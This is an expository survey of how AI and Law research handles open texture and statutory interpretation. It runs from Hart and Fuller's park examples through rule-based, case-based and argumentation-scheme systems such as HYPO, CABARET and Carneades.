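# Open texture, hard cases and statutory interpretation in AI and Law research

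## What open texture means and why it troubles a legal program

Researchers in AI and Law build programs that model legal reasoning by applying statutes to facts, comparing a new dispute with past decisions, or constructing the arguments open to each side. Their research community took shape in the 1980s, and *AI and Law*, a short history of the field by Rissland, Ashley and Loui, lists open texture among the central issues it went on to tackle. A concept has open texture if no definition, however careful, can settle whether it applies in every possible case.

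The stock example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), who imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers an automobile, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. In Hart's terms, which are still used, a word has a core of settled meaning, where nobody doubts that it applies, and a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Hart concluded that the argument "no vehicle may enter; this is a vehicle; so this may not enter" is as valid for roller skates as for a bus. But deduction does not supply the second premise for roller skates, so somebody has to decide whether they are vehicles.

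Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that a longer rule would not fix this, for two reasons. The first is ignorance of fact, since lawmakers cannot know every combination of circumstances that will arise and so cannot provide for each. The second, which follows from the first, is indeterminacy of aim. When the lawmakers wrote the park rule, they decided that peace and quiet was worth the exclusion of cars, buses and motorcycles, but they never weighed it against the pleasure of children in toy cars with electric motors. They had no aim on that question, so studying the word "vehicle" cannot reveal one. Whoever rules on the toy car makes the choice for the first time, and in doing so settles a little more of what "vehicle" means in this rule.

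A legislature can fix an answer in advance by declaring some features of the ordinary car necessary and sufficient. Hart grants that this brings predictability, but it settles future questions "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake in them. Maxims of interpretation reduce the doubt without removing it, because they are themselves general rules in general words. On Hart's account, a judge in the penumbra treats the plain case much like a precedent and asks whether the new object resembles it closely enough in the respects that matter. Later programs such as CABARET tried to add this reasoning by comparison to reasoning by rules.

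### Waismann's gold and Hart's bicycle

The 1958 article refers only to the "open character" of language. The phrase "open texture" comes from Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle who moved to Britain in 1938. In "Verifiability" (1945), Waismann argued that observation cannot conclusively verify statements about physical objects. His examples, quoted at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019), are deliberately strange. Is the animal next door a cat if it later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back from the dead? Is a substance gold if it passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation? Hardly anyone hesitates over "gold" today, but Waismann's point is that somebody might one day have to. In Shapiro and Roberts's formulation, a predicate *P* has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established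 use of *P* nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether *P* holds of *a*, so a predicate can have open texture even if no such object exists.

Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, points to an endnote in *The Concept of Law* that cites Waismann's paper, and describes how Hart changed the idea. Waismann was concerned with language that describes, where the question is what to call a strange thing. Hart was concerned with language that prescribes, where the question is which things a word in a rule covers. Waismann's question becomes hard only in bizarre cases, whereas Hart's is hard even for a bicycle, which anybody could have foreseen. Zeifert regards these as different degrees of one phenomenon, which seems right about the words. But Hart's indeterminacy of aim has no obvious counterpart in Waismann, since someone who reports a cat next door is not pursuing an aim like keeping a park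 quiet.

AI and Law researchers changed the term's meaning again. Edwina Rissland and David Skalak, who built CABARET, call a concept open-textured when no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines it. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, call a concept open-textured when the law does not state its conditions tightly and leaves the courts to resolve them case by case. The first definition concerns the concept's logical form, while the second concerns who settles its meaning. A concept can meet the second definition but not the first if a statute gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a term but one of them contains a word that the courts must still interpret.

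Both definitions also classify concepts as open or closed according to how things now stand, which Waismann's does not. Bench-Capon and Visser contrast "aged over 65 years", which one might think can be applied definitively, with good cause for a late claim. Waismann would presumably reply with the case of a claimant who had been frozen for thirty years. That case has no practical importance for somebody building a benefits program, which is a fair reason for the narrower usage, but it means that "open-textured" in this literature is often used for concepts whose application is simply not yet settled.

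Vagueness is one of several problems that look like open texture but need a different fix. A vague word lacks a sharp boundary along a scale. A ban on "tall" vehicles leaves doubt about a van of medium height, and a two-metre limit removes that doubt. Waismann held that more accurate rules can fix vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts cite Simon Blackburn's example of "mother", a word that was not vague, but whose application came into doubt once one woman could supply the egg, another carry the child and a third raise it. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes the contrast, arguing that Waismann's notion of vagueness as fluctuating use of a word was problematic, and that he was wrong to see open texture as the possibility of vagueness.

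Ambiguity is a choice between separate meanings, as when a park bans "tanks" and might mean armoured vehicles or water containers. A broad standard, such as "reasonable care", is instead a deliberate choice by lawmakers who know from the start that cases will vary too much for a list of required acts. They leave individuals, and then courts, to weigh what each case requires. With an unstated exception, the word clearly applies but the rule may not. An ambulance is a vehicle, but a ban on vehicles may not cover one that comes for someone who has collapsed by the pond. Hart thought a rule could have open-ended exceptions and still be a rule. His example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* is a promise to visit a friend, which is binding in general even though a medical emergency would excuse breaking it.

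### Fuller's truck and Dworkin's principles

On Hart's account, the core of a rule at least looks safe to automate. Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked this idea of a safe core. Suppose local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, yet it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. Fuller argued that easy cases are easy because we already know enough about the rule's purpose. A noisy automobile must stay out whether the rule protects quiet or saves people strolling in the park from injury, so we don't notice that we consulted a purpose.

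Fuller's other example is a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning sits upright and gently snores. Another man has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger slept, but Fuller asks whether a judge who frees him and fines the other man has been unfaithful to the law, and plainly expects the answer no.

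*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* partly answers this objection. It describes plain cases as the familiar ones, which recur in similar contexts and on which people generally agree, and a truck on a pedestal is hardly a familiar context. But this answer makes automation harder, because if the core depends on context, the word "truck" is not enough to show that a case lies inside it.

Ronald Dworkin objected instead to what Hart said about the penumbra. Hart was a legal positivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* defines positivism as the view that law is a social construction, a matter of what people have ordered, decided or practised. Gordon (1990), in *An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues*, summarizes the simple version relevant to AI and Law as the view that the set of valid rules is incomplete and that judges have discretion where the rules don't settle a case.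 Dworkin replied that principles constrain judges there too. In a well-known example, *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889), the statute on wills did not bar a murderer from inheriting from the victim, but the court refused the inheritance on the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong. So a case may have a right answer even where the rules leave a gap, if the principles converge on one.

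Positivists have two answers. The first is that Hart's judge makes a choice but must be able to defend the resemblance behind it as relevant and close, so discretion is not whim. The second is that a legal system can make principles part of its law through what Hart called the rule of recognition, the accepted test by which officials identify valid law. Hart said so in the postscript to the 1994 edition of *The Concept of Law*. Whether principles always leave one right answer remains in dispute. A program builder can stay neutral on that, because on either view a hard case, one on which competent lawyers could reasonably disagree, requires weighing, which a chain of if-then rules does not do.

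### The rule as code

The best-known early attempt to run a statute as a program left out the weighing. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Horn clauses, rules with one conclusion and any number of conditions, which the programming language Prolog can execute. The opening provision becomes roughly this rule: *x* is a British citizen if *x* was born in the United Kingdom, on a date *y* on or after the Act came into force, and on that date *x* had a parent who was a citizen or was settled in the country. The program replaces each defined term with its definition until only undefined terms remain, and the user supplies whether those apply.

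Some of the undefined terms are dates and places, while others are good character, reasonable excuse and sufficient knowledge of English. For terms of the second kind, Sergot and colleagues chose the simplest course, which was to assume that the condition holds and attach it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They considered adding rules of thumb from earlier cases but decided against it. They said they were not simulating legal reasoning, and they had picked this Act partly because it had no case law yet.

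Even so, the code includes some interpretation of the Act. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as born there to a qualifying parent, which implies citizenship from birth. The program dates citizenship from the day somebody finds the child, because nobody can be expected to know the exact time of birth. This interpretation is sensible and probably harmless.

Bench-Capon and Visser trace the program's deeper limitation to how it handles failure. If it cannot prove a condition, it treats the condition as false, so the clauses for each concept must cover every case where the concept applies. All definitions are therefore complete, and the open texture moves to the lowest-level questions. The program treats a question about good character the same way as one about date of birth, computing with whatever answer the user gives. Two users may answer the same question differently,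 and the program does not detect the difference.

A programmer need not read a coded rule that way. Bench-Capon and Visser distinguish three readings. Suppose the code says that a thing is a vehicle if it is a car, a bus or a motorcycle. Each reading gives a different result for a bicycle at the park gate.

- **Complete definition.** The list is all there is. A bicycle is not on it, so the program concludes that a bicycle is not a vehicle and may enter. The answer is definite, but nobody with authority ever decided it. If the programmer leaves "vehicle" undefined instead, the program asks the user whether a bicycle is a vehicle, which is what the user wanted to know.
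- **Partial definition.** The list gives conditions that suffice for being a vehicle, and failing them shows nothing. The programmer can add conditions that suffice for *not* being one, say that a child can carry the thing in one hand. A bicycle meets neither set, and the program gives no answer. This matches Hart's penumbra neatly, and it leaves the user without help at the point of difficulty. It does nothing about Fuller's objection either: add trucks to the list, and the war memorial is a vehicle.
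- **Defeasible reason.** Each rule holds unless a stronger reason against it appears, so rules may conflict. One might count as a vehicle anything that carries a person fast enough to injure a pedestrian, and another might exclude anything without a motor. Both apply to the bicycle, and the program now has an argument for each side.

The reading as defeasible reasons comes closest to what lawyers do, but it needs a way to resolve conflicts between reasons. Bench-Capon and Visser list a general principle, such as preferring the more specific rule; a recorded judgment that one reason outweighs another; or a decision by the user. Jaap Hage's Reason-Based Logic uses recorded judgments, lets several weaker reasons together defeat a stronger one, and allows argument about the weighing itself. Somebody still has to supply the weights, and ranking the safety of strollers above the convenience of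 cyclists means settling the aim that Hart described as unsettled.

How much this matters in practice depends on how many cases are clear. In 1987, Richard Susskind defended purely deductive systems on the ground that rules do have a core and that lawyers can be trusted to know the limits of what a program can handle. Philip Leith had denied that there are clear cases, citing apparently clear ones that courts decided in unexpected ways. Susskind answered that Leith was confusing clear cases with clear rules. Gordon formalizes the positivist notion of a clear case using the rules *T*, the facts *F* and a conclusion *g*. The case is clear when *T* ∪ *F* ⊨ *g* or *T* ∪ *F* ⊨ ¬*g*, that is, when the rules and facts together entail the conclusion or its denial. In the park example, *T* must contain a rule such as "car → vehicle" to express the core. Gordon thinks Leith has a point against this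 notion, because courts rewrite existing rules as well as adding new ones at the edges. Gordon instead calls a case clear when all known interpretations of the law give the same result, so a later decision can turn a clear case into a hard one.

Having a language model write the code does not remove the problem of open texture. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose that a language model translate legal texts into a formal language and that a small, separate checker accept or reject the result, as proof assistants do for machine-written mathematics. They still have to divide the law into two parts. The first part consists of "bound determinations" such as German filing deadlines, where a month counted from 31 January ends on the last day of February and a deadline falling on a Sunday moves to the next working day. For these, the checker certifies that the answer follows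 from the formalized rules.

For open-textured questions, by contrast, the checker certifies only the structure of the argument. When the issue is whether Congress may regulate an activity for its effect on interstate commerce, the checker can confirm that the analysis addressed all five factors of the constitutional test in the right order. But the language model judges whether the activity is "economic in nature", one of the five factors, and the checker cannot verify that judgment. The certificate also does not guarantee that the formalized rules state the law correctly. Heydari and Leowald present a design and some worked examples, without benchmark results.

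They expect the open-textured side to shrink as courts decide more cases. On their account, a court that has held a moped to be a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians has also settled that a motor scooter is one. Precedent often works this way, but one of their own illustrations is a counterexample. A US court of appeals ruled that a dredge was not a "vessel" because an earlier decision had excluded a comparable construction platform. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that the dredge was a vessel. A program that had stored the earlier answer as part of the core would have kept giving it.

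## Programs that combine rules with past cases

The British Nationality Act program left its user to interpret every undefined term, including terms on which lawyers might disagree. Anne Gardner, a lawyer and computer scientist, wanted a program that could detect such disagreement. Gardner's Stanford dissertation, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, which MIT Press published in revised form in 1987, argues that a legal program must separate the questions it is competent to answer from those that lawyers "could seriously argue either way". The program should answer the easy questions and, for each hard one, work out the consequences of either answer.

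Gardner tried combining rules with past cases on law school exam problems about contract formation. In these problems, the student reads an exchange of messages and says whether the parties have a contract, which usually requires one side to make an offer and the other to accept it. Judges developed most of this law case by case, but the legal profession had restated it as rules, so Gardner had both rules and examples to encode.

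The program represents a negotiation as a network of four states: the parties have no legal relations, an offer is pending, a contract exists, or a contract exists and a proposal to modify it is pending. Events such as an acceptance or a rejection move the parties from one state to another. About 20 legal rules define these events. About 100 fact patterns stand in for past cases, though they describe typical situations rather than actual decisions.

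A person first translates the exam problem into logical notation. The program then takes the messages in order and tries to work out what legal event each one was. Sooner or later it reaches a predicate that no legal rule defines any further, such as whether some words show a willingness to be bound. It handles the predicate like this:

1. It looks for a tentative answer in its common-sense rules, which cover the ordinary meaning of words and acts.
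2. It looks for stored fact patterns that match the problem and bear on the predicate.
3. If common sense gives an answer and no pattern points the other way, the question is easy and the answer stands.
4. If common sense gives an answer and every matching pattern points the other way, the program takes the word to have a technical legal meaning. That meaning overrides common sense, and the question is still easy.
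5. If the matching patterns conflict with each other, the question is hard.
6. If common sense gives no answer, patterns that agree can supply one. If nothing matches, the question is hard.

A shop window illustrates step 4. Common-law courts generally treat a priced coat in the window as an invitation to customers to make an offer, although most people would say the shop is offering the coat for sale. If all the stored patterns on shop displays followed the courts, the program would conclude there was no offer and raise no issue. Hard questions also arise when two legal rules compete, in which case the program keeps both and treats the point as open.

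### The salt telegrams

Gardner's main example concerns a carload of salt. On 1 July a buyer telegraphs a seller that it has customers for salt and needs a carload immediately, and asks whether the seller will supply one at $2.40 per hundredweight. On 12 July the seller telegraphs back that it accepts the buyer's offer, with payment in cash on delivery. The next day the buyer mails a purchase order accepting the seller's "offer of July 12", on a printed form that allows thirty days for payment. Later that day another supplier quotes $2.30, and the buyer telegraphs the seller to ignore the purchase order. This telegram arrives before the purchase order.

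The seller's telegram could be an acceptance, a counteroffer or a new offer. It is an acceptance, as the seller calls it, if the first telegram was an offer that was still open after eleven days and the cash term does not matter. If the cash term does matter, the seller's telegram is a counteroffer, which rejects the original terms and proposes new ones. If the buyer was only asking about supply, or the buyer's offer had lapsed, the seller's telegram is a new offer.

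If the parties already had a contract on 12 July, the purchase order can only be a proposal to change it, and the buyer backed out too late. If the seller's telegram was an offer or a counteroffer, the purchase order may have been an acceptance that took effect when it was mailed, as mailed acceptances normally do under American law. But the thirty-day payment term may have prevented the purchase order from being an acceptance, in which case the buyer backed out in time. The program follows these branches and produces nine analyses of the whole exchange. It arranges them in a tree that branches at the hard questions and omits the easy ones, which it has already answered.

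### Too many hard questions

Nine analyses may be welcome in an exam, where students earn marks for spotting issues, but they would be less useful to someone deciding whether to ship the salt. Edwina Rissland, reviewing Gardner's book in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 1988, objected that a realistic case base always holds contrary cases, so a program that treats every conflict between cases as a sign of difficulty will classify too many questions as hard. Gardner's fact patterns partly hide this problem, because someone writing typical patterns can leave out the stray decisions found in real case law. Rissland proposed discarding the weak contrary cases first, then checking whether any conflict remains. That requires some measure of weakness, which Gardner's program lacks because a stored pattern either matches the facts or does not.

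Gordon suspected that the program also finds too many issues for another reason. As it works backwards from a goal, it seems to test each condition locally, without checking whether the answer could change the outcome. If a supposed contract fails on every view because nobody accepted an offer, a dispute about the wording of its price term is not an issue in the case. On Gordon's definition, a proposition is an issue only if it belongs to a minimal consistent set of legal interpretations that, together with the agreed facts, entails the conclusion somebody wants. "Minimal" means that the proof fails if any member is removed. Gordon worked only from the book's description and did not demonstrate the fault in the program itself.

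Gordon also formalized the rival test mentioned earlier, under which a case is clear if all known interpretations agree. Let *I* be the set of known interpretations, which may contradict one another, *C* the uncontested facts and *g* the conclusion at stake. The law is underdetermined if no consistent subset of *I*, combined with *C*, entails either *g* or ¬*g*. It is overdetermined if there are consistent subsets *A* and *B* such that *A* ∪ *C* ⊨ *g* and *B* ∪ *C* ⊨ ¬*g*. A case is clear if the law is neither underdetermined nor overdetermined, or if the only open issues are factual.

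The law may not settle whether a houseboat is a "home" under the constitutional limits on police searches. It is underdetermined if no interpretation covers houseboats, and overdetermined if courts have ruled both ways. A police officer who knows that courts have disagreed can avoid the risk of an unlawful search by getting a warrant. A program restricted to one consistent set of rules would have to leave the question unanswered or choose one line of precedent and omit the other.

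Susskind called a case "retrospectively hard" if it looked clear until a new interpretation reversed the expected result. Gordon is willing to count such cases as clear. People can plan around the law as long as some legal risks are smaller than others, even if none is zero.

Rissland's objection also applies to this definition, because a single contrary precedent is enough to make the law overdetermined. To fix this, Gordon suggested using accepted priority rules to choose between interpretations before the program counts them, so that a higher authority defeats a lower one and a later rule defeats an earlier one. This is close to discarding weak cases, except that it judges weakness by rank and date and ignores how well the facts fit. Gordon had not implemented the test for clear cases and expected it to be intractable or worse, even with a finite set of interpretations. Neither approach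 reasons by analogy, as Hart's judge does in the penumbra.

### HYPO and its dimensions

Rissland and Kevin Ashley, then a doctoral student, had meanwhile built HYPO, a program that argued by analogy. It covered American trade-secret law and had 33 cases. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon calls it the most influential project in AI and Law.

Cases can be legally similar even when their facts look very different. In one famous line of decisions, a scaffold, an elevator and a coffee urn all counted as relevantly similar to a car because each posed a hidden danger. HYPO therefore compares cases along 13 dimensions. One is the number of outsiders to whom a company has voluntarily disclosed its secret; the more outsiders, the weaker the company's claim. Another rates the company's security measures on an eight-point scale, from minimal precautions to non-disclosure agreements with employees. Several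 others are yes-or-no.

HYPO treats one precedent as more on point than another only if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other shares, plus at least one more. A precedent that shares three dimensions with the new case therefore does not outrank one that shares two different ones, and HYPO assigns no weights to settle the matter. In the argument, one side cites its best precedent. The other side distinguishes it by pointing to differences that hurt the first side, and cites counterexamples, to which the first side then replies. Fitting a statistical boundary between winning and losing cases was not a serious alternative with 33 cases, and Bench-Capon adds that lawyers do not reason that way.

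This makes Rissland's remedy somewhat more specific, since a contrary case is weak if the other side can distinguish it or cite a case that is more on point. But HYPO worked from case law and did not interpret statutes.

### CABARET and the near miss

In *A History of AI and Law in 50 papers*, Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues recall that a panel at the field's first international conference, in 1987, presented rule-based and case-based reasoning as competitors. Rissland and David Skalak combined the two in one program, CABARET, which they described in the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies* in 1991. One reasoner chains if-then rules taken from a statute. The other compares cases along dimensions, as HYPO does. Each can run alone, and a controller uses about 36 heuristics to choose the next step based on their results. For example, if one reasoner gets stuck, the controller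 tries the other, and if one reaches a conclusion, the controller checks it with the other.

CABARET's most distinctive heuristics concern near misses, where a rule fails on exactly one condition. CABARET treats a near miss as a sign that the rule may be worth arguing for and directs the case-based reasoner to the missing condition, whereas an ordinary rule-based program would treat it like any other failure. Gardner's program uses examples to decide whether a question is hard, while CABARET uses cases to argue about the rule itself. Which argument a side needs depends on whether the rule's conditions hold and whether that side wants the rule to apply.

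| The side's aim | All conditions hold | A condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| The rule should apply | Confirm the hit: analogize to cases where the conditions held and the rule applied | Broaden the rule: analogize to cases where the rule applied although the condition failed |
| The rule should not apply | Discredit the rule: analogize to cases where the conditions held and the result still did not follow | Confirm the miss: analogize to cases where the condition failed and the claim failed with it |

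Each side also has to distinguish the cases its opponent would cite. Suppose a tax rule requires a taxpayer to use a room exclusively for business, and the taxpayer's mother slept there for two nights at Christmas. The taxpayer wants to broaden the rule and looks for a decision that forgave some trivial private use. The tax authority wants to confirm that the requirement was not met, so it cites decisions that refused the deduction and points out that the private use in the taxpayer's precedent was even slighter.

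Once the rules have isolated the condition in dispute, the case-based reasoner can also ignore differences between cases that bear only on other conditions. Bench-Capon regards this as a significant improvement on HYPO, and later systems kept this feature.

### The professor's home office

CABARET dealt with the American income tax deduction for a home office. One way taxpayers can qualify under the statute is by using part of the home exclusively and regularly as their principal place of business. An employee must also use it for the convenience of the employer. Rissland and Skalak encoded this area of law with 10 rules, 14 dimensions, 23 real cases and 6 hypothetical ones.

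One worked example is *Weissman v. Commissioner*. David Weissman, a philosophy professor at City College in New York, did about 80 percent of his work, mostly research and writing, in two rooms of his ten-room apartment. The college gave him only a shared office, where he could not safely leave equipment. The tax authority refused his home-office deduction. A professor's principal place of business seems to be the college, and the Tax Court agreed, but the statute does not specify whether "principal" refers to where someone spends the most time or where the most visible part of the job takes place.

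The case is a near miss because one condition, "principal place of business", fails. The controller therefore has the case-based reasoner search for precedents that would broaden the rule in the taxpayer's favour. The leading one is *Drucker v. Commissioner*, in which a court of appeals accepted that the principal place of business of musicians at the Metropolitan Opera was the home studio where they practised. CABARET draws an analogy between the two cases because both included evidence of how often the taxpayer used the home office, and in both the taxpayer needed it to do the job. It concludes that the requirement can count as met, and outputs the supporting precedent and the analogy.

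The court of appeals had also found for Weissman in 1984, relying on *Drucker*. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that the method works, because Rissland and Skalak knew the outcome when they chose the dimensions. One dimension, whether the job requires a home office, already contains much of the court's reasoning. The demonstration does show that the program can assemble the kind of argument that persuaded the court, and that a reader can inspect each step of the argument.

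The law has since changed. In 1993 the Supreme Court, in *Commissioner v. Soliman*, told courts to compare the importance of the work done at each location as well as the time spent there, and Congress widened the definition a few years later. Someone would have to revise the case base after each change, and a new test may alter which dimensions matter as well as which cases are good law.

Both Gardner's program and CABARET depend heavily on people to encode the facts. A person who records that a home office was "necessary" has already made a contestable judgment, which the program then treats as a fact. The evidence for both programs comes from worked demonstrations. Neither team ran its program on unseen problems and compared the results with the judgments of independent lawyers, so nobody knows how often Gardner's program would have called a question easy that lawyers found hard. *Artificial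 intelligence approach to legal reasoning* describes its heuristics as "initial". Rissland and Skalak deliberately excluded arguments from a statute's purpose and from legislative intent, so CABARET could broaden the home-office rule by citing *Drucker* but not by appealing to Congress's reasons for restricting the deduction.

### Later hybrids and a real case

Several later systems addressed parts of these problems. SPIRE, from Rissland's group, reduced the encoding work by using a few analysed cases to retrieve similar decisions from a much larger collection of texts, then highlighting the passages relevant to a chosen feature. BankXX, from the same group, searched a network of cases and legal theories for pieces of an argument about personal bankruptcy. Bench-Capon considers its evaluation among the most detailed in the field, and also says that evaluation is still a problem for AI and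 Law.

Ashley and Vincent Aleven replaced HYPO's dimensions with factors in a teaching program called CATO. Each factor is either present or absent and always favours the same side. This made it practical to analyse 148 cases, but the analyst had to decide in advance where to draw the line. For example, the analyst had to decide when security measures were too weak to help the company, a question HYPO had left open to argument.

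Factors also made it easier to turn cases into rules. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor showed that a precedent can become two conflicting rules and a priority between them. For example, a company might have used security measures but disclosed its secret to outsiders, and still won its case. One rule is then that security measures favour the company, the other is that disclosure favours the defendant, and the decision ranks the first above the second. Somebody had to supply such rankings for the defeasible rules described earlier, whereas here they come from the courts.

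Gardner later compared these models with practice while working for the Special Master whom the Supreme Court had appointed to hear *United States v. Alaska*, a dispute over who owned submerged land off Alaska's north coast. *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning* reports that existing models could account for a "disappointingly small" share of the reasoning in the case. The Master's report cited more than forty statutes, and nobody could have known in advance which ones to encode. When the parties disputed whether to measure Alaska's waters from the shore or from the end of a mile-long pier, they argued about a pipeline statute and the powers of army engineers. The report interpreted "permanent" by relying on a decision that had held that eight years was long enough, though that decision had nothing to do with submerged land.

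Parts of the work did resemble the programs. The Master had to decide whether the waters of southern Harrison Bay were landlocked, and the best precedents were five other bays with two arms. Using maps of each, the Master placed the bays on a numerical scale and found that Harrison Bay fell in the landlocked range. Neither side objected. This scale is very like a dimension in HYPO, except that HYPO's programmers had to choose their dimensions beforehand, while the Master worked out this one for the dispute at hand.

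The models were less able to handle a question about the rule's logical form. A treaty defines a bay in two sentences. One lists general conditions, such as landlocked waters, and the other provides that an indentation is not a bay unless its area is at least that of a semicircle drawn across its mouth. A programmer would naturally require both the general conditions and the semicircle test. Alaska argued from the drafting history that passing the semicircle test was enough, a view that some scholars had also considered. CABARET can generate an argument that a rule should apply even though one of its conditions fails, but it works from a fixed list of conditions. The Master rejected Alaska's reading of the history. Gardner points out that if he had accepted it, he would have had to decide whether drafting history may override the syntax of the text.

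## Modeling arguments about what a statute means

In its argument about the bay treaty, Alaska set the drafting history against the syntax. Lawyers defend readings like these with interpretive canons, which are recognized maxims for reading legal texts, but the canons often support conflicting readings. CABARET could not represent such a conflict because Rissland and Skalak had left out arguments from purpose and legislative intent. Later researchers set out to model the canons.

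Most models of these arguments start from a list by the legal theorists Neil MacCormick and Robert Summers. Their comparative study *Interpreting Statutes* (1991) identified eleven types of argument that lawyers use in many legal systems. MacCormick later grouped these types as linguistic, systemic and purposive.

| Group | Argument from | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Ordinary meaning | The one a native speaker would give the word |
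| Linguistic | Technical meaning | The specialist sense, if the word and its context are technical |
| Systemic | Contextual harmonization | The one that fits the rest of the statute and related statutes |
| Systemic | Precedent | The one that fits earlier judicial interpretations |
| Systemic | Analogy | The one closest to the meaning in similar provisions elsewhere |
| Systemic | Legal concept | The one that follows established legal doctrine about the concept |
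| Systemic | General principles | The one that conforms best to established legal principles |
| Systemic | History | The one that has developed over time |
| Purposive | Purpose | The one that serves the aim of the provision or statute |
| Purposive | Substantive reasons | The one that serves a goal fundamental to the legal order |
| All three | Intention | The one the legislature intended |

MacCormick treated intention separately because the notion is ambiguous and because a lawyer can infer an intention from the wording, the surrounding law or the statute's goals.

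The list puts Fuller's objection to Hart in a form that a program can use, as two arguments with incompatible conclusions. The argument from ordinary meaning supports keeping the war-memorial truck out of the park, and the argument from purpose supports letting it in.

The Italian jurist Giovanni Tarello (1980) had listed fourteen types of argument. Many overlap with the eleven, but Tarello also included arguments for rejecting a reading because it produces an absurdity, leaves a gap in the law, brings two provisions into conflict or makes some words redundant. *Arguments of statutory interpretation and argumentation schemes* (Macagno and Walton, 2017) merged the two lists and used a American case to illustrate Tarello's argument *a contrario*, that the law does not cover what it does not mention. An appeals court had required unusually detailed complaints from people suing a municipality.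 The Supreme Court held that the ordinary "short and plain statement" was enough, because the federal rules required such detail for fraud and mistake but did not mention municipalities.

### From canon to scheme

Walton, Sartor and Macagno (2016), in *An argumentation framework for contested cases of statutory interpretation*, turned the canons into argumentation schemes, reusable patterns of defeasible argument. They use one template for all of them, in which *E* is an expression, *D* the document it occurs in and *M* a proposed meaning:

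- **Major premise:** if reading *E* in *D* as *M* satisfies the canon's condition, then *E* in *D* should be read as *M*.
- **Minor premise:** reading this expression in this document in this way satisfies the condition.
- **Conclusion:** this expression should be read in this way.

A negative canon, such as the one against redundancy, replaces "should" with "should not". Some canons can be used for or against a reading, depending, for example, on whether it fits or clashes with the context. An argument can also address only part of a term's meaning, by claiming that the term includes or excludes some subclass.

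*Dunnachie v Kingston-upon-Hull City Council* illustrates the template. An employee who claimed unfair dismissal wanted compensation for humiliation, injury to feelings and distress. The British statute allowed compensation for "loss", which the employer said meant financial loss. Under the ordinary-meaning scheme, the employer argues that the statute should be read as ordinary speakers would understand it, and that they use "loss" for financial loss. The employee can use the same template to argue from technical meaning for a broader reading that includes emotional loss. The employer can answer *a contrario* that Parliament would have chosen a different word if it had meant more than the usual sense.

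The hardest part of using the template is establishing the minor premise. Showing that people commonly understand "loss" as financial takes a further argument with its own evidence. The British Nationality Act program similarly left the open texture in its lowest-level questions, but with the template the other side can contest the answer.

Three critical questions help a challenger contest the chosen reading of a statute: what other readings should be considered, what reasons there are for rejecting them, and what reasons there are for thinking one of them is better than the chosen reading or equally good. Walton and colleagues add that asking these questions is not enough to defeat an argument, because the challenger has to say what the rival reading is.

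### The dismissed employee in Carneades

Walton and colleagues evaluated whole disputes with a simplified version of Carneades, a program that Gordon helped to design. Carneades represents a dispute as a graph of statements linked by arguments for and against them. An argument can support or attack a premise of another argument. The user describes an audience by listing the statements it accepts and giving each argument a weight between 0 and 1. The program then calculates which conclusions are acceptable to that audience under a chosen standard of proof, such as preponderance of the evidence.

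The analysis of *Dunnachie* turns on precedent, because each side had one:

1. The employer cites *Norton Tool Co. v Tewson*, which had held that "loss" meant financial loss only. Contextual harmonization points the same way, since the word has that meaning elsewhere in the statute.
2. The employee cites Lord Hoffmann's statement in *Johnson v Unisys* that "loss" could extend to emotional loss. This supplies a rival reading, as the first critical question asks, and a reason to prefer it, as the third asks.
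3. The employer attacks the premise that the statement is a precedent. MacCormick had given three reasons: it was not necessary to the decision in *Johnson*, other courts had not followed it, and the House of Lords could have overruled *Norton* but did not.
4. The employer also defends *Norton* as a precedent that courts had followed many times and that gave an acceptable rationale.
5. If the audience accepts these reasons, Carneades no longer treats the statement in *Johnson* as an accepted precedent. The employee's argument fails, and "loss" means financial loss.

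The House of Lords also ruled for the employer, but this match is not evidence that Carneades can predict decisions, because Walton and colleagues assume that the audience accepts all the reasons in steps 3 and 4. They describe two other ways to model the dispute. In one, MacCormick's reasons attack the inference from *Johnson* instead of a premise. In the other, *Johnson* is a real precedent but only a persuasive one, so the binding precedent in *Norton* outranks it. Lawyers can use the graph to see which premises decide the case, but they have to judge for themselves whether those premises are true.

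Adding up the weights on each side makes sense only if the arguments are independent, and interpretive arguments often aren't. For example, an argument from ordinary meaning and an argument from intention may both rest on the same few words.

### From one reason to a conclusion

A single canon gives only a *pro tanto* conclusion, one that holds as far as that reason goes. To reach a conclusion all things considered, a program has to compare every argument for and against each reading. Walton and colleagues formalize this step in the style of ASPIC+, a framework for building arguments from strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible ones. The ordinary-meaning canon becomes a defeasible rule:

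*E* occurs in *D*, and reading *E* in *D* as *M* fits ordinary language ⇒ BestInt(*E*, *D*) ≡ *M*

BestInt(*E*, *D*) stands for the best legal interpretation of the expression *E*, and ≡ means that this interpretation is the same concept as *M*. A strict rule then applies the interpretation to individuals. If the best interpretation of "loss" is financial loss, a person has a "loss" under the statute if and only if that person has a financial loss. The output is an ordinary predicate, which a rule-based program can use.

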